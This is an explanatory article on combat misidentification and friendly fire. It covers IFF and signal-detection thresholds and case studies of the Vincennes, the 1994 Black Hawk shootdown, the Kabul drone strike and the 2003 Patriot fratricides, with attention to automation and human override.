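# Combat Misidentification and Its Lessons for AI Perception

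## What is combat misidentification, and how do forces tell friend from foe?

Combat identification is the process of deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile or neutral, accurately enough to act on the answer. The object may be an aircraft on a radar screen, a ship at night or a warm shape in a tank gunner's sight. Combat misidentification means getting that answer wrong. When it leads soldiers to attack their own or allied forces, the result is called fratricide, or friendly fire. Misidentification can also lead them to attack an airliner, but that is not called fratricide.

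Soldiers mistook friends for enemies long before radar. In 1758 two British detachments, one of them under George Washington, mistook each other for the French on a foggy evening in Pennsylvania and killed between 13 and 40 men. Crews now fire modern weapons at objects they cannot see, often with only seconds to decide, and the first shot usually kills.

Misidentification is only one cause of friendly fire. An artillery crew can load the wrong powder charge, or a unit can stray into its neighbour's field of fire. A pilot can also bomb the wrong coordinates without having mistaken a friendly vehicle for a hostile one. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, reproduces an Army analysis of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. In direct fire, the shooter aims at a visible target. The Army attributed 26 percent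 of the incidents to target misidentification and 45 percent to poor coordination, with inexperience and unknown factors making up the rest. According to the study, sorting incidents this way is partly arbitrary, since a lost gunner who fires on a friendly tank has failed at both navigation and identification.

Cruz (1996), in *Fratricide in Air-Land Operations*, attributed fratricide to the loss of situational awareness, meaning knowledge of where everyone is, and the lack of positive target identification. Good awareness can compensate for poor identification, and vice versa. In mock battles at the US Army's National Training Center, half of 18 simulated fratricides could have been avoided if the shooter had known where a neighbouring unit was, and only a sixth could not have been avoided without a device that identified the individual vehicle. Aircrews may be becoming more prone to losing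 situational awareness. Rasmussen (2007), a US Navy commander, warned in the thesis *The Wrong Target* that crews increasingly released weapons on coordinates supplied by someone else.

### How common is friendly fire?

In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 percent, and accounted for 72 of the 467 wounded. For decades, military writers had used the rule of thumb that friendly fire causes about 2 percent of casualties.

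The Office of Technology Assessment argued that the old figure was wrong and that much of the apparent increase came from better evidence. Casualty forms had no entry for fratricide, and in Vietnam-era records it was listed under headings such as "misadventure". A full account of an incident could end a career. Often nobody knew who had fired, but surviving physical evidence tended to reveal mistakes that the participants had missed. After a night battle off Guadalcanal, the crew of the US cruiser *Atlanta* found nineteen hits from shells carrying green dye, the colour assigned to another American cruiser. Depleted uranium made hits from American tanks identifiable in 1991, because only those tanks fired it and it marked whatever it struck.

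The most reliable figures on friendly fire come from medical surveys. A battalion doctor, James Hopkins, traced the cause of every wound in his unit in New Georgia and Burma during the Second World War. Under the Army's later definition, which excludes accidents, friendly fire caused 13 percent of the deaths and 14 percent of the wounds. On Bougainville, also in the Pacific, it caused 15 percent of deaths according to a survey and 24 percent according to autopsies on 91 of the dead. For Vietnam, Army researchers counted injuries from four weapon types that almost certainly only American or allied troops carried. Those weapons alone caused 11 percent of US casualties.

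These surveys cover only a few units, often fighting in jungle, so they cannot supply a rate for whole wars. They are still much better evidence than the 2 percent figure, which is not based on a comparable count. The Defense Science Board (1996), an advisory committee to the Pentagon, adopted 10 to 20 percent as the historical range. Rasmussen, however, cited a range of 2 to 20 percent and held that the rate had risen considerably since the Second World War. Older figures also depend on what they count. The French general Alexandre Percin alleged that France's own artillery caused 75,000 of its 3.3 million casualties in the First World War, which is a little over 2 percent from artillery alone.

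The Gulf War percentage should also be read with care. The 35 deaths came from a small number of events, and a missile that malfunctioned in flight, rather than misidentification, caused seven of them. The enemy also killed very few Americans, which inflates the percentage. The 35 deaths equal well under 1 percent of the 20,000 or more enemy dead.

### Where identity comes from

Air defence crews work with tracks, which are a radar system's records of individual moving objects. Each track has a number, a position and an assigned identity. According to the U.S. Air Force doctrine manual *Counterair Operations* (2019), sensors detect a track, a person or system identifies and labels it, and data links pass the label on as fast as possible. A wrong label therefore spreads as fast as a correct one. The evidence for a label comes from three kinds of source.

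Cooperative sources depend on the object's help. The best known is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a friendly transponder replies to a coded radio signal. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of the congressional study, describes the Mark XII system, which shares its frequencies with civil aviation. An interrogator, aimed along the radar beam, transmits a pair of pulses at 1,030 megahertz. The gap between the pulses indicates the mode, or type of question: 3 microseconds for Mode 1, 5 for Mode 2 and 8 for Mode 3. The transponder answers at 1,090 megahertz with two framing pulses 20.3 microseconds apart. Each of the twelve slots between them holds a pulse or nothing, which allows 4,096 different replies. Airliners use Mode 3 to give an identifying code and Mode C to report altitude.

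Anyone can send those civil replies, so armed forces add an encrypted mode. In Mode 4, the interrogation signal contains up to 32 coded pulses, and the transponder does not reply unless they match the current key. If they match, it replies with three pulses after one of 16 possible delays. NATO doctrine now lists the newer Mode 5 as the standard for entering a theatre of operations.

A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A neutral aircraft has no military key. A friendly one may have a broken transponder or the wrong key, or jamming may block its reply. Some crews also switch the equipment off. Experienced pilots told the congressional researchers that they did so over Vietnam when entering enemy airspace, for fear that a stray query would trigger a reply and give them away. IFF therefore sorts aircraft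 into "friend" and "unknown", and classifying an unknown aircraft as hostile requires other evidence.

Data links that share positions are the other main cooperative source. If every friendly unit reported its exact location without delay, a shooter could identify the enemy by elimination, but only where no neutrals were present. In a busy shipping lane or air route, the remaining contacts could be enemies or neutrals.

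Non-cooperative sources need no help from the object. They include its shape, speed, altitude and emissions, since radios and radars transmit at characteristic frequencies. Some radars can recognise an engine type from the way its spinning blades shift the returning signal. Unlike IFF, these methods can point positively to an enemy, but they recognise equipment, which does not always show who owns it. The Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same engine. In 1991 Syria, an ally, had the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew the same French aircraft as France.

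Procedural sources rely on agreement about who should be where. Planners set aside zones in which missile batteries may treat any aircraft as hostile, with safe corridors for friendly aircraft, and crews use flight schedules to know what to expect. Corridors have to move often, because an enemy who watches the traffic soon finds them. US tests in the early 1990s showed how important this separation is by having missiles and fighters share the same airspace. Simulated fratricide exceeded 30 percent in some cases, so high that the Defense Science Board did not take the figure at face value.

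### Two errors and one threshold

A crew can misidentify an object in two ways. A false hostile is a friendly or neutral object that the crew classifies as an enemy. A missed threat is an enemy object that the crew classifies as friendly, neutral or harmless. Signal detection theory, which radar engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, describes how the two errors are related.

Suppose each object gets a score for how hostile it looks on the evidence. Hostile objects score higher on average, but scores vary within each group, and the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, usually written d′, is how well the evidence separates the groups. If the scores in both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, d′ is the distance between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. The threshold is the score above which the crew calls an object hostile. The table assumes 100 hostile and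 100 friendly objects, with friendly scores averaging zero and a standard deviation of one.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold | Hostile, called hostile | Missed threats | False hostiles | Friendly, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 93 | 7 | 31 | 69 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 69 | 31 | 7 | 93 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 93 | 7 | 7 | 93 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 saves 24 friends but lets 24 more enemies through. Only better evidence, as in the last row, reduces one kind of error without increasing the other. In practice, the numbers of friends and enemies in the sky are seldom equal. How much to trust a "hostile" label depends strongly on the base rate, the share of hostile objects among all those being judged.

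Armed forces set thresholds through rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a crew may fire. *Avoiding Fratricide*, another chapter of the congressional study, contrasts the defence of an aircraft carrier with fighters covering a wide area. A single attacker that gets through can cripple a carrier, so in wartime its defenders assume that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless they have evidence that it is friendly. They mostly need a device that confirms friends. The fighters have other defences behind them, so their pilots can assume that an unknown aircraft might be friendly and need a device that confirms enemies.

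A strict threshold for firing also gets people killed, because an enemy who isn't shot can shoot back. In the Gulf War, US rules for air-to-air combat required three things before a pilot fired: no IFF reply, a positive sign that the aircraft was hostile, and agreement from a source outside the cockpit. Patriot missile batteries had orders not to fire at aircraft at all. Coalition forces shot down none of their own aircraft. But Iraq's air force posed little threat, so the war revealed little about how dangerous such caution would be against a stronger one.

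People also move the threshold without orders. In training exercises, air defence gunners who had just come under simulated attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, though nobody had taught them to. In data from the National Training Center, fratricide became less common as ranges shortened and targets grew easier to recognise, then rose steeply at the very shortest ranges. *Avoiding Fratricide* attributes the rise to the stress and confusion of close combat. Frightened crews accept weaker evidence, so the threshold probably falls at the ranges where targets are easiest to recognise.

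### From a score to a shot

The Defense Science Board described identification as a series of steps. Each source gives a statistical indication, a person or a computer combines the indications, and the result is a declaration of "friendly", "hostile", "neutral" or "don't know". Rules of engagement, which may include numerical thresholds, then govern the decision to fire.

A learned classifier fits the same chain. It is a program that learns how to score from labelled examples, whereas older software follows rules written by engineers. Given an image or a radar return, it computes a score for each class, and a threshold turns the scores into a label. Training mainly affects sensitivity. Someone still has to choose which error to risk when setting the threshold, even if that choice goes unnoticed in a default setting. A score of 0.9 may not mean a 90 percent chance of being right unless testers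 have checked the scores against outcomes. Designers can let the classifier abstain, or answer "unknown", when no score is high enough. Without that option, it gives every object a definite label, however poor the evidence.

By 1996 the Defense Science Board thought that the burden of combining so many sources was becoming too great for people and that automation had to take over some of it. That leaves open what the person at the console does, and three arrangements are possible:

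- **A person must approve.** The machine recommends and cannot fire until someone agrees.
- **A person may veto.** The machine acts on its own unless someone stops it. This is supervisory control.
- **No person can intervene.** The machine classifies and fires, and people have influence only beforehand, through its design, its settings and the decision to switch it on.

If the operator hesitates or does nothing, the first two differ because a system that requires approval won't fire, while one that only allows a veto will. In both, the safeguard is the override, in which a person rejects the machine's classification or cancels what it is about to do.

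An override helps only if the person notices that something is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checks that would have exposed an error, can affect an operator who must press a button for every launch as much as one who only watches. An operator who approves every recommendation unchecked will not catch any of the targets the machine wrongly labels hostile.

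## How can people misidentify a target when their sensors are right?

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, then the most capable naval system for tracking aircraft and guiding missiles against them, tracked the airliner correctly from take-off until the missiles hit. Its data tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily along a civil air route, but the crew thought a fighter was diving towards them.

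Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the tapes and recorded radio traffic with what the crews remembered, so readers can follow, almost minute by minute, how the crew's beliefs came to differ from their own ship's data.

### What the crew expected

The crew had good reason to expect an air attack. A week earlier, Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter, and perhaps three, to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civil airfield. Intelligence reports warned of trouble over the 4 July holiday, and an Iraqi jet had hit the US frigate *Stark* the year before. Crews were under local orders to label every track coming out of Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". An airliner leaving Bandar Abbas would therefore keep that label until the crew had evidence to change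 it.

The *Vincennes* was also in a gunfight. Iranian speedboats had fired near its helicopter that morning, and Captain Will Rogers took the ship towards them at high speed, opening fire at 10:13 Iranian time. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, criticises the move. The boats' fire was probably a warning, and the chase took the ship into Iranian waters against standing orders. The rules did let a ship pursue an attacker there if the threat continued, so whether Rogers broke them depends on whether the boats were still a threat. Four minutes after the ship opened fire, an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas and headed for it. Iranian fighters had flown from the same airfield during a battle with US ships in April, and this looked like a repeat.

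### Seven minutes

The table sets the recorded position of Flight 655 beside events in the ship's operations room. Distances are in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

| Iranian time | Airliner, from the ship's data | In the operations room |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | An operator labels the new track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
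| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14; one of the ship's two main guns jams |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles; one officer calls out that the aircraft may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire; some of the crew later remember a descent starting here |
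| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | An operator begins calling out updates at every gap in the talk |
| 10:24:05 | under 12 miles, above 12,370 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The F-14 label came from a real signal that belonged to another aircraft. Flight 655's transponder answered on the civil Mode 3, with the code 6760 throughout. Mode 2 is military, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft equipped for it. But the identification supervisor saw a Mode 2 reply with the code 1100, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. He saw it on a separate IFF display that showed replies from only one band of distance at a time. The band did not follow a selected aircraft, so the operator had to move it by hand. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway and then did not move the band for almost 90 seconds. By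 then the airliner had flown on, but the display was still showing replies from around the airfield. Layers of air over the Gulf were carrying radar signals unusually far that morning, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply. Fogarty's team never established which aircraft did.

The main Aegis computer, which matches each reply to a track, never attached a Mode 2 code to the airliner, but the crew still acted on what the supervisor had said. Within the same minute, another operator labeled the track "F-14" on the room's large screens, and Rogers's chief adviser on air threats reported an inbound F-14 to headquarters. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped manage the air picture, queried the aircraft again and got only Mode 3. This persuaded nobody, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode 3.

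The schedule check failed partly because Flight 655, due to leave at 09:50, took off 27 minutes late. Cox also cites the dark room and the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai. When the supervisor found no matching flight, the crew took this as evidence that the aircraft was not an airliner, although half-hour delays are common for airlines.

One officer did suggest the correct identification. At about 10:21 he saw the track rising slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and called "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, to Rogers and his adviser. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard, but nobody followed up on the suggestion.

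Rogers later listed sixteen considerations behind his decision. Several would have looked much the same for an airliner. The aircraft flew straight towards the ship, but so would any airliner on that air route, because the ship had manoeuvred to within a mile of the route's centre. The aircraft answered none of nine radio warnings. Five went out on a military frequency, and the task force's briefing for newly arrived ships had said that commercial aircraft would not reply there. The other four went out on a civil emergency frequency, which a pilot busy with take-off and two sets of controllers was probably not monitoring. The aircraft was three or four miles off the centre of a corridor 20 miles wide, which Rogers thought unusual for an airliner. It gave off no detectable radar signals, and he noted that an F-14 can fly with its radar off.

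He did give that last point some weight. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off because he had no electronic evidence of a fighter. He then heard that the aircraft was descending and speeding up.

### The view from USS *Sides*

The frigate *Sides* was about 18 miles from the *Vincennes* and shared data with it, and its crew also heard the aircraft reported as an F-14. Commander David Carlson had the aircraft illuminated with missile radar, which a fighter's warning receiver would normally detect, but the aircraft did not react. He saw it climbing through 11,000 feet, saw no emissions that suggested an F-14, and judged that it was no threat. Some of his crew had already decided that it was a civil flight, and an observer remembered growing excitement and shouting about a commercial aircraft.

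This comes close to a controlled comparison, since two crews had largely the same data at the same time and reached opposite judgements. It is imperfect because the *Sides* was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was crossing its path rather than coming at it. Carlson also relied partly on the fact that the aircraft would not pass close to his own ship and on F-14s' limited ability to attack ships, neither of which proves that the aircraft was civilian. Still, the comparison shows that a crew could look at the available data and not see an attack. According to Cox, Carlson kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture than his own.

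### Did the mistakes change the outcome?

The senior officers who endorsed Fogarty's findings disagreed about this. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, held that neither the F-14 label nor the reported descent was decisive. Without the label, the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile". It was still closing on a ship in combat and ignoring warnings, and an attacker could have transmitted a civil code or flown a civil air route to disguise itself. If Crowe was right, the passengers died more because of the crew's threshold for firing than because of any misreading, since hardly any evidence available in those minutes could have cleared the aircraft.

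General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". His view fits Rogers's behaviour better. Rogers held fire at 20 miles because he lacked evidence, so he was still open to it, and Fogarty's own report describes altitude as one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile. Headquarters, which had no usable live data of its own, also agreed to the engagement partly because the *Vincennes* had identified the aircraft as an F-14. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's data system alone.

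### Scenario fulfilment

The false descent is the hardest part of the case to explain. The tactical information coordinator reported that the aircraft was losing about 1,000 feet per mile, while the readout on his console would have shown it climbing. Several other people also remembered a descent. Yet in the ship's taped radio warnings, members of the same crew had given altitudes of 4,000, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, the last about two minutes before the shot.

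Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for advice and relied heavily on it. He proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who expects a certain course of events unconsciously distorts incoming information to fit it. In the experts' words, "the mind may reject incongruent data". Once the coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14 attack, he expected a dive and reported one.

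Scenario fulfilment is a strong form of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Ordinary confirmation bias is enough to explain why the crew took a silent radar to mean that a fighter was deliberately not transmitting, because that evidence was ambiguous. But the instruments clearly showed an altitude of 11,000 feet and rising, so scenario fulfilment can explain the reported descent only if it can lead someone to report a number his instrument did not show.

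Fogarty allowed for a simpler error, in which the coordinator called out only the range and his listeners took it for altitude, or he confused the two himself. The arithmetic supports this explanation more than Fogarty's brief mention suggests. If each figure were heard as thousands of feet, an aircraft approaching from eleven miles to ten to nine would seem to lose exactly 1,000 feet per mile. Expectation would still matter, because people expecting a dive would be quick to mistake falling ranges for falling altitudes.

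This does not explain the figure of 7,800 feet that several crew members remembered. The airliner passed through that altitude again as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile struck. Fogarty used this to explain one controller's memory, and it may explain others. The ship did not record its internal voice circuits, so nobody can compare what the crew remembered with what they said before the shot.

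### The track-number explanation

In a 1992 book, Rogers argued that his crew had read real data about a different aircraft rather than imagined the descent.

The ship's records show how that could have happened. The *Vincennes* first gave Flight 655 the track number 4474. The *Sides* was reporting the same aircraft as 4131, and at about 10:18 the Aegis computer detected the duplicate and kept 4131. At about 10:21 the British warship *Manchester* used the number 4474 to transmit data on a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the *Vincennes* who still thought of the airliner as 4474 and asked for that track would have received data on the wrong aircraft. Cox states as fact that Rogers asked about 4474 and was correctly told it was descending at 450 knots, because the number now belonged to a US Navy jet approaching its carrier.

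Dotterway's master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), supported Rogers's argument. It used graphs and regression to compare the altitudes, ranges and speeds on the tapes with those that witnesses remembered, and concluded that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart. A later article, *The Vicennes incident*, treats the swapped number as one possible cause.

The best evidence for the swap is the speed the crew reported. The airliner never flew much faster than 385 knots before the missiles hit, yet two of the crew remembered 445 or 450, and the ship's written report that day gave 445. When a fire-control operator on the *Vincennes* selected track 4474 for five seconds at about 10:22, the aircraft over the Gulf of Oman was flying at 448. Several people also said the descent began around then. Fogarty's team could not recover the console actions of Rogers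 and his two closest advisers, so the tapes do not rule out that one of them called up 4474, the airliner's old number.

Fogarty found that no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once. This official finding is weaker evidence against a mix-up than it seems, because Rogers's argument concerns a different number, 4474, which two aircraft carried one after the other.

The swap does not easily explain all of the coordinator's reports, because the aircraft over the Gulf of Oman was 110 miles from the ship, at 11,900 feet. An operator reading its data would have seen that range beside the altitude. The coordinator remembered giving his reports mile by mile from eleven miles inwards, and only the airliner was that close. The system had also dropped track 4474 some 40 seconds after the fire-control operator looked at it, apparently before that run of reports began. A single answer of "descending,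 450 knots" could have come from the wrong track, but the later reports need another explanation.

Neither side has much independent support. Dotterway relied on interviews with Rogers and the public version of Fogarty's report. Cox cites Fogarty's report and a later history, but Fogarty's report does not reach Cox's conclusion. On the other side, five psychologists told Congress in October 1988 that stress and predictable failings of judgement had contributed to the shootdown, but they had worked from the official documents. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) contrasts their testimony with the view of a Navy medical team that had visited the ship and thought it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most of them experienced with the equipment, would all misperceive the same thing.

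The visitors may not have been the medical experts on whom Fogarty relied. He signed his report on 28 July, and the team that Roberts describes left on 7 August after three days with the crew. Roberts, who supervised Dotterway's thesis, treats the two groups as the same, which would mean that the experts contradicted themselves.

Both explanations can be partly true. A wrong track could have produced the first report of a descent, and expectation could have led people to keep believing it. The swap cannot have caused the F-14 label, which came first, and it does not explain why people with the correct altitude on their own consoles did not look. Scenario fulfilment describes what happened on the *Vincennes* well, but nothing in the case tests it, and an investigator can apply it afterwards to almost any mistaken belief.

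### One error, several witnesses

Five people can all misperceive the same thing if they don't judge it separately. Crowe noted that three others had backed the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but that it was unclear whether they had reached that belief independently. They were listening to the same voice circuits.

The F-14 label had spread in the same way. Several people believed they had heard it from the ship's signals-intelligence room, which would have made the room a second source alongside the IFF code. The operator there denied sending such a report. Fogarty thought the room probably had sent one, but Crist was not convinced. Either way, the crew treated the identification as better supported than it was.

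A second observer is a better check on the first when the two judge independently. Suppose two observers each mistake a friendly aircraft for a hostile one 10% of the time. If they judge independently, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If the second always agrees with the first, both will be wrong 10% of the time, yet the person deciding whether to fire will hear two observers agree.

Rank and trust made the crew's judgments on the *Vincennes* even less independent. Rogers was watching the boats and relied on his air adviser, an officer with five years on the ship, who relied on the petty officers. The adviser had the altitude on a console in front of him but did not check it. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he told the investigators. Rogers had left the ship's regular air-defence post to a man with only on-the-job training so that he could have the adviser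 at his side. The replacement pressed "engage" four times when the system was prompting him to select a weapon. Crist thought the change had removed a double check. The tactical information coordinator considered the replacement weak and took the lead himself, and was shouting by the end.

The same thing happened in a far smaller group on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. All 26 people aboard died. The F-15s were supposed to sweep the zone before other allied aircraft entered. Nobody had told the pilots that the helicopters were already inside, so they expected any aircraft they met to be Iraqi.

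The sensors were less useful here than Aegis had been. The Air Force's accident investigation board found that the helicopters were using the IFF code for flights over Turkey instead of the one for Iraq. In the encrypted mode, the lead pilot got a momentary friendly reply and then nothing, and the board could not establish why. The pilots could still check by eye, the method people usually trust most. The leader flew past and identified the helicopters as Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq operated. The Black Hawks carried American flags, but their large fuel tanks on stub wings made them look more like Hinds to a pilot passing at speed.

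The procedure required two identifications, so the leader asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman made his own pass and radioed "tally two", meaning he could see two aircraft. The leader took this as agreement that they were Hinds. According to the board, the wingman had not been able to identify them and did not say so. The only identification was therefore the leader's, and it was wrong. The airborne radar crew controlling the flight had earlier tracked the helicopters as friendly, but it acknowledged the report of Hinds without objecting. The leader may have taken the lack of objection as further support, since the crew's job was to know where friendly aircraft were.

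### Nobody had the job of disagreeing

Several people in these cases had the right answer or the means of finding it. On the *Vincennes*, an officer said "possible COMAIR". Carlson worked out on the *Sides* that the aircraft was no threat. The radar crew over Iraq had displayed the helicopters as friendly. None of them stopped the attack, and none was specifically assigned to argue that the target was not hostile. A person who doubts an identification in those conditions has to interrupt a superior during a fight, with information that seems weaker than the superior's.

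Dotterway described this as a lack of negative feedback, the corrective signals that keep a system stable, and considered it more important than stress. A thermostat provides such feedback by switching the heating off when a room gets too warm. On the *Vincennes*, the reports mostly supported the same conclusion. The coordinator used every pause on the circuit to update the officers in case the surface battle distracted them, but no one used the pauses to give reasons to wait.

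People can misidentify a target even without severe time pressure. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, which left little time for anyone to build a case against the prevailing view. Those responsible for the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had far more time and still misidentified their target.

American forces were then evacuating people through Kabul's airport, where an Islamic State bomber had killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans three days earlier. They had intelligence warnings of another attack, involving a white Toyota Corolla. They tracked one such car with drones for about eight hours, then fired a missile that killed its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation. The analysts had mistaken his ordinary stops for attack preparations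 and the water containers he loaded for explosives.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed errors in execution, combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. The cameras had worked, and video recorded about two minutes before the launch showed a child at the site, though Said thought this was easy to miss in real time.

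Analysts gathered more observations over the eight hours, but most were ambiguous in the same way. A man who visits several addresses and loads heavy containers may be planning an attack or doing his job. Analysts who already believed they were following a bomber could count each stop as a little more evidence, so their confidence grew during the day. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, said afterwards that about 60 pieces of intelligence had pointed to an imminent attack. Together they would have been strong evidence if each had independently identified Ahmadi's car, but much of the case against him depended on the mistaken belief that this was the right Corolla.

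Said recommended that strike teams working under such pressure include a "red team", people assigned to challenge the prevailing interpretation. Long surveillance is still useful despite his findings, because it gives analysts a chance to find out who someone is. In Kabul, they might have done so by asking who occupied the office where Ahmadi worked. Inquiries like Said's also begin with strikes that went wrong, so they cannot show how often hours of watching have led a crew to leave an innocent person alone.

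## What happened in 2003 when the Patriot system classified friendly jets as missiles?

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot system shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed all three airmen aboard. Patriot is a mobile system in which a radar and a computer find targets and guide missiles to them. In both cases, the computer showed an enemy missile that did not exist, and the crew believed it. On the *Vincennes*, the computer had tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew misread the situation.

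### How a jet could count as a missile

The Army sent its Patriot batteries to the war to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), they had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal to destroy the radar. A jet was therefore in little danger from a Patriot if the software identified it correctly, but the crew could fire at once if the software labelled it as an anti-radiation missile.

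The Patriot's software classified an object as a missile largely by how it flew. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the computer compared a track's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles. These criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide.

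Broad criteria, like a low threshold, miss fewer threats but produce more false hostiles. In the view of the RAF's inquiry, the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria also carry a risk, since Iraq might have acquired a type that intelligence had missed. But these batteries stood under the return routes of a large friendly air force, so they were bound to encounter many more friendly jets than enemy missiles.

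### Semi-automatic and automatic

After the software labelled a track hostile, the system's response depended on its mode. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight. The fullest account of these modes is in *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

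Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, describe the switch to automatic as trading control with the computer. The alternative is sharing control, where the person and the computer handle different parts of the task at the same time. Hawley's main complaint is that Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, so operators had few chances to influence what the computer did next.

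One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the company had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles. Safeguard's computer was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, with no time for a person to approve each shot. So much was at stake that its designers could tolerate a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft that are often hard to identify. Hawley's early studies supported the view that its software was too "brittle" to use automatically against aircraft, meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

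During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraq's Scuds, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to take part in each step. Analysts still dispute how many Scuds they hit, but the Army regarded the result as a triumph. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. None ended in a shootdown, and the Army grew more willing to rely on automatic mode. By 2003, Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", in the Defense Science Board's words. This suited the heavy missile attacks that planners expected.

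### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, Tornado ZG710, the second of a pair, was returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a new symbol on the screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query but got no reply because the jet's transponder had a fault unknown to the airmen. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew fired. The Patriot struck the jet at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

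The Tornado was descending to land, which made its flight profile fit the Patriot system's criteria for a missile. The Patriot crew had accurate information about the jet's movement but the wrong label for it, whereas the *Vincennes* crew had wrongly believed that the aircraft they were tracking was diving.

It is unclear how long the crew had to question the label. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at under ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as the track's first appearance and the change of label. The difference matters because the RAF's inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed if the crew had held fire. With a minute, the crew could have waited briefly for that to happen, but with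 under ten seconds and what looked like a missile heading for them, they would have had to risk their lives on the computer being wrong.

The inquiry also listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that it fired automatically. According to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile themselves. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that would probably have helped them recognise the track as friendly.

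Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the shootdown, but the inquiry's findings don't support a claim that strong. The software might have made the same mistake without anyone dying if the crew had been in touch with headquarters, or if the planners of the jet's return route had accounted for the Patriots' locations.

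The two governments also explained the event differently. US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the failed transponder and disciplined nobody. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported its finding that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The British inquiry accepted that the transponder had failed and that a reply would have saved the jet. But it also blamed the Patriot's criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training, and Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. The British explanation is better. A silent transponder is weak evidence that an object is hostile, and it led to a launch only because the software and the rules gave silence so much weight.

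### An F-16 fires on a Patriot battery

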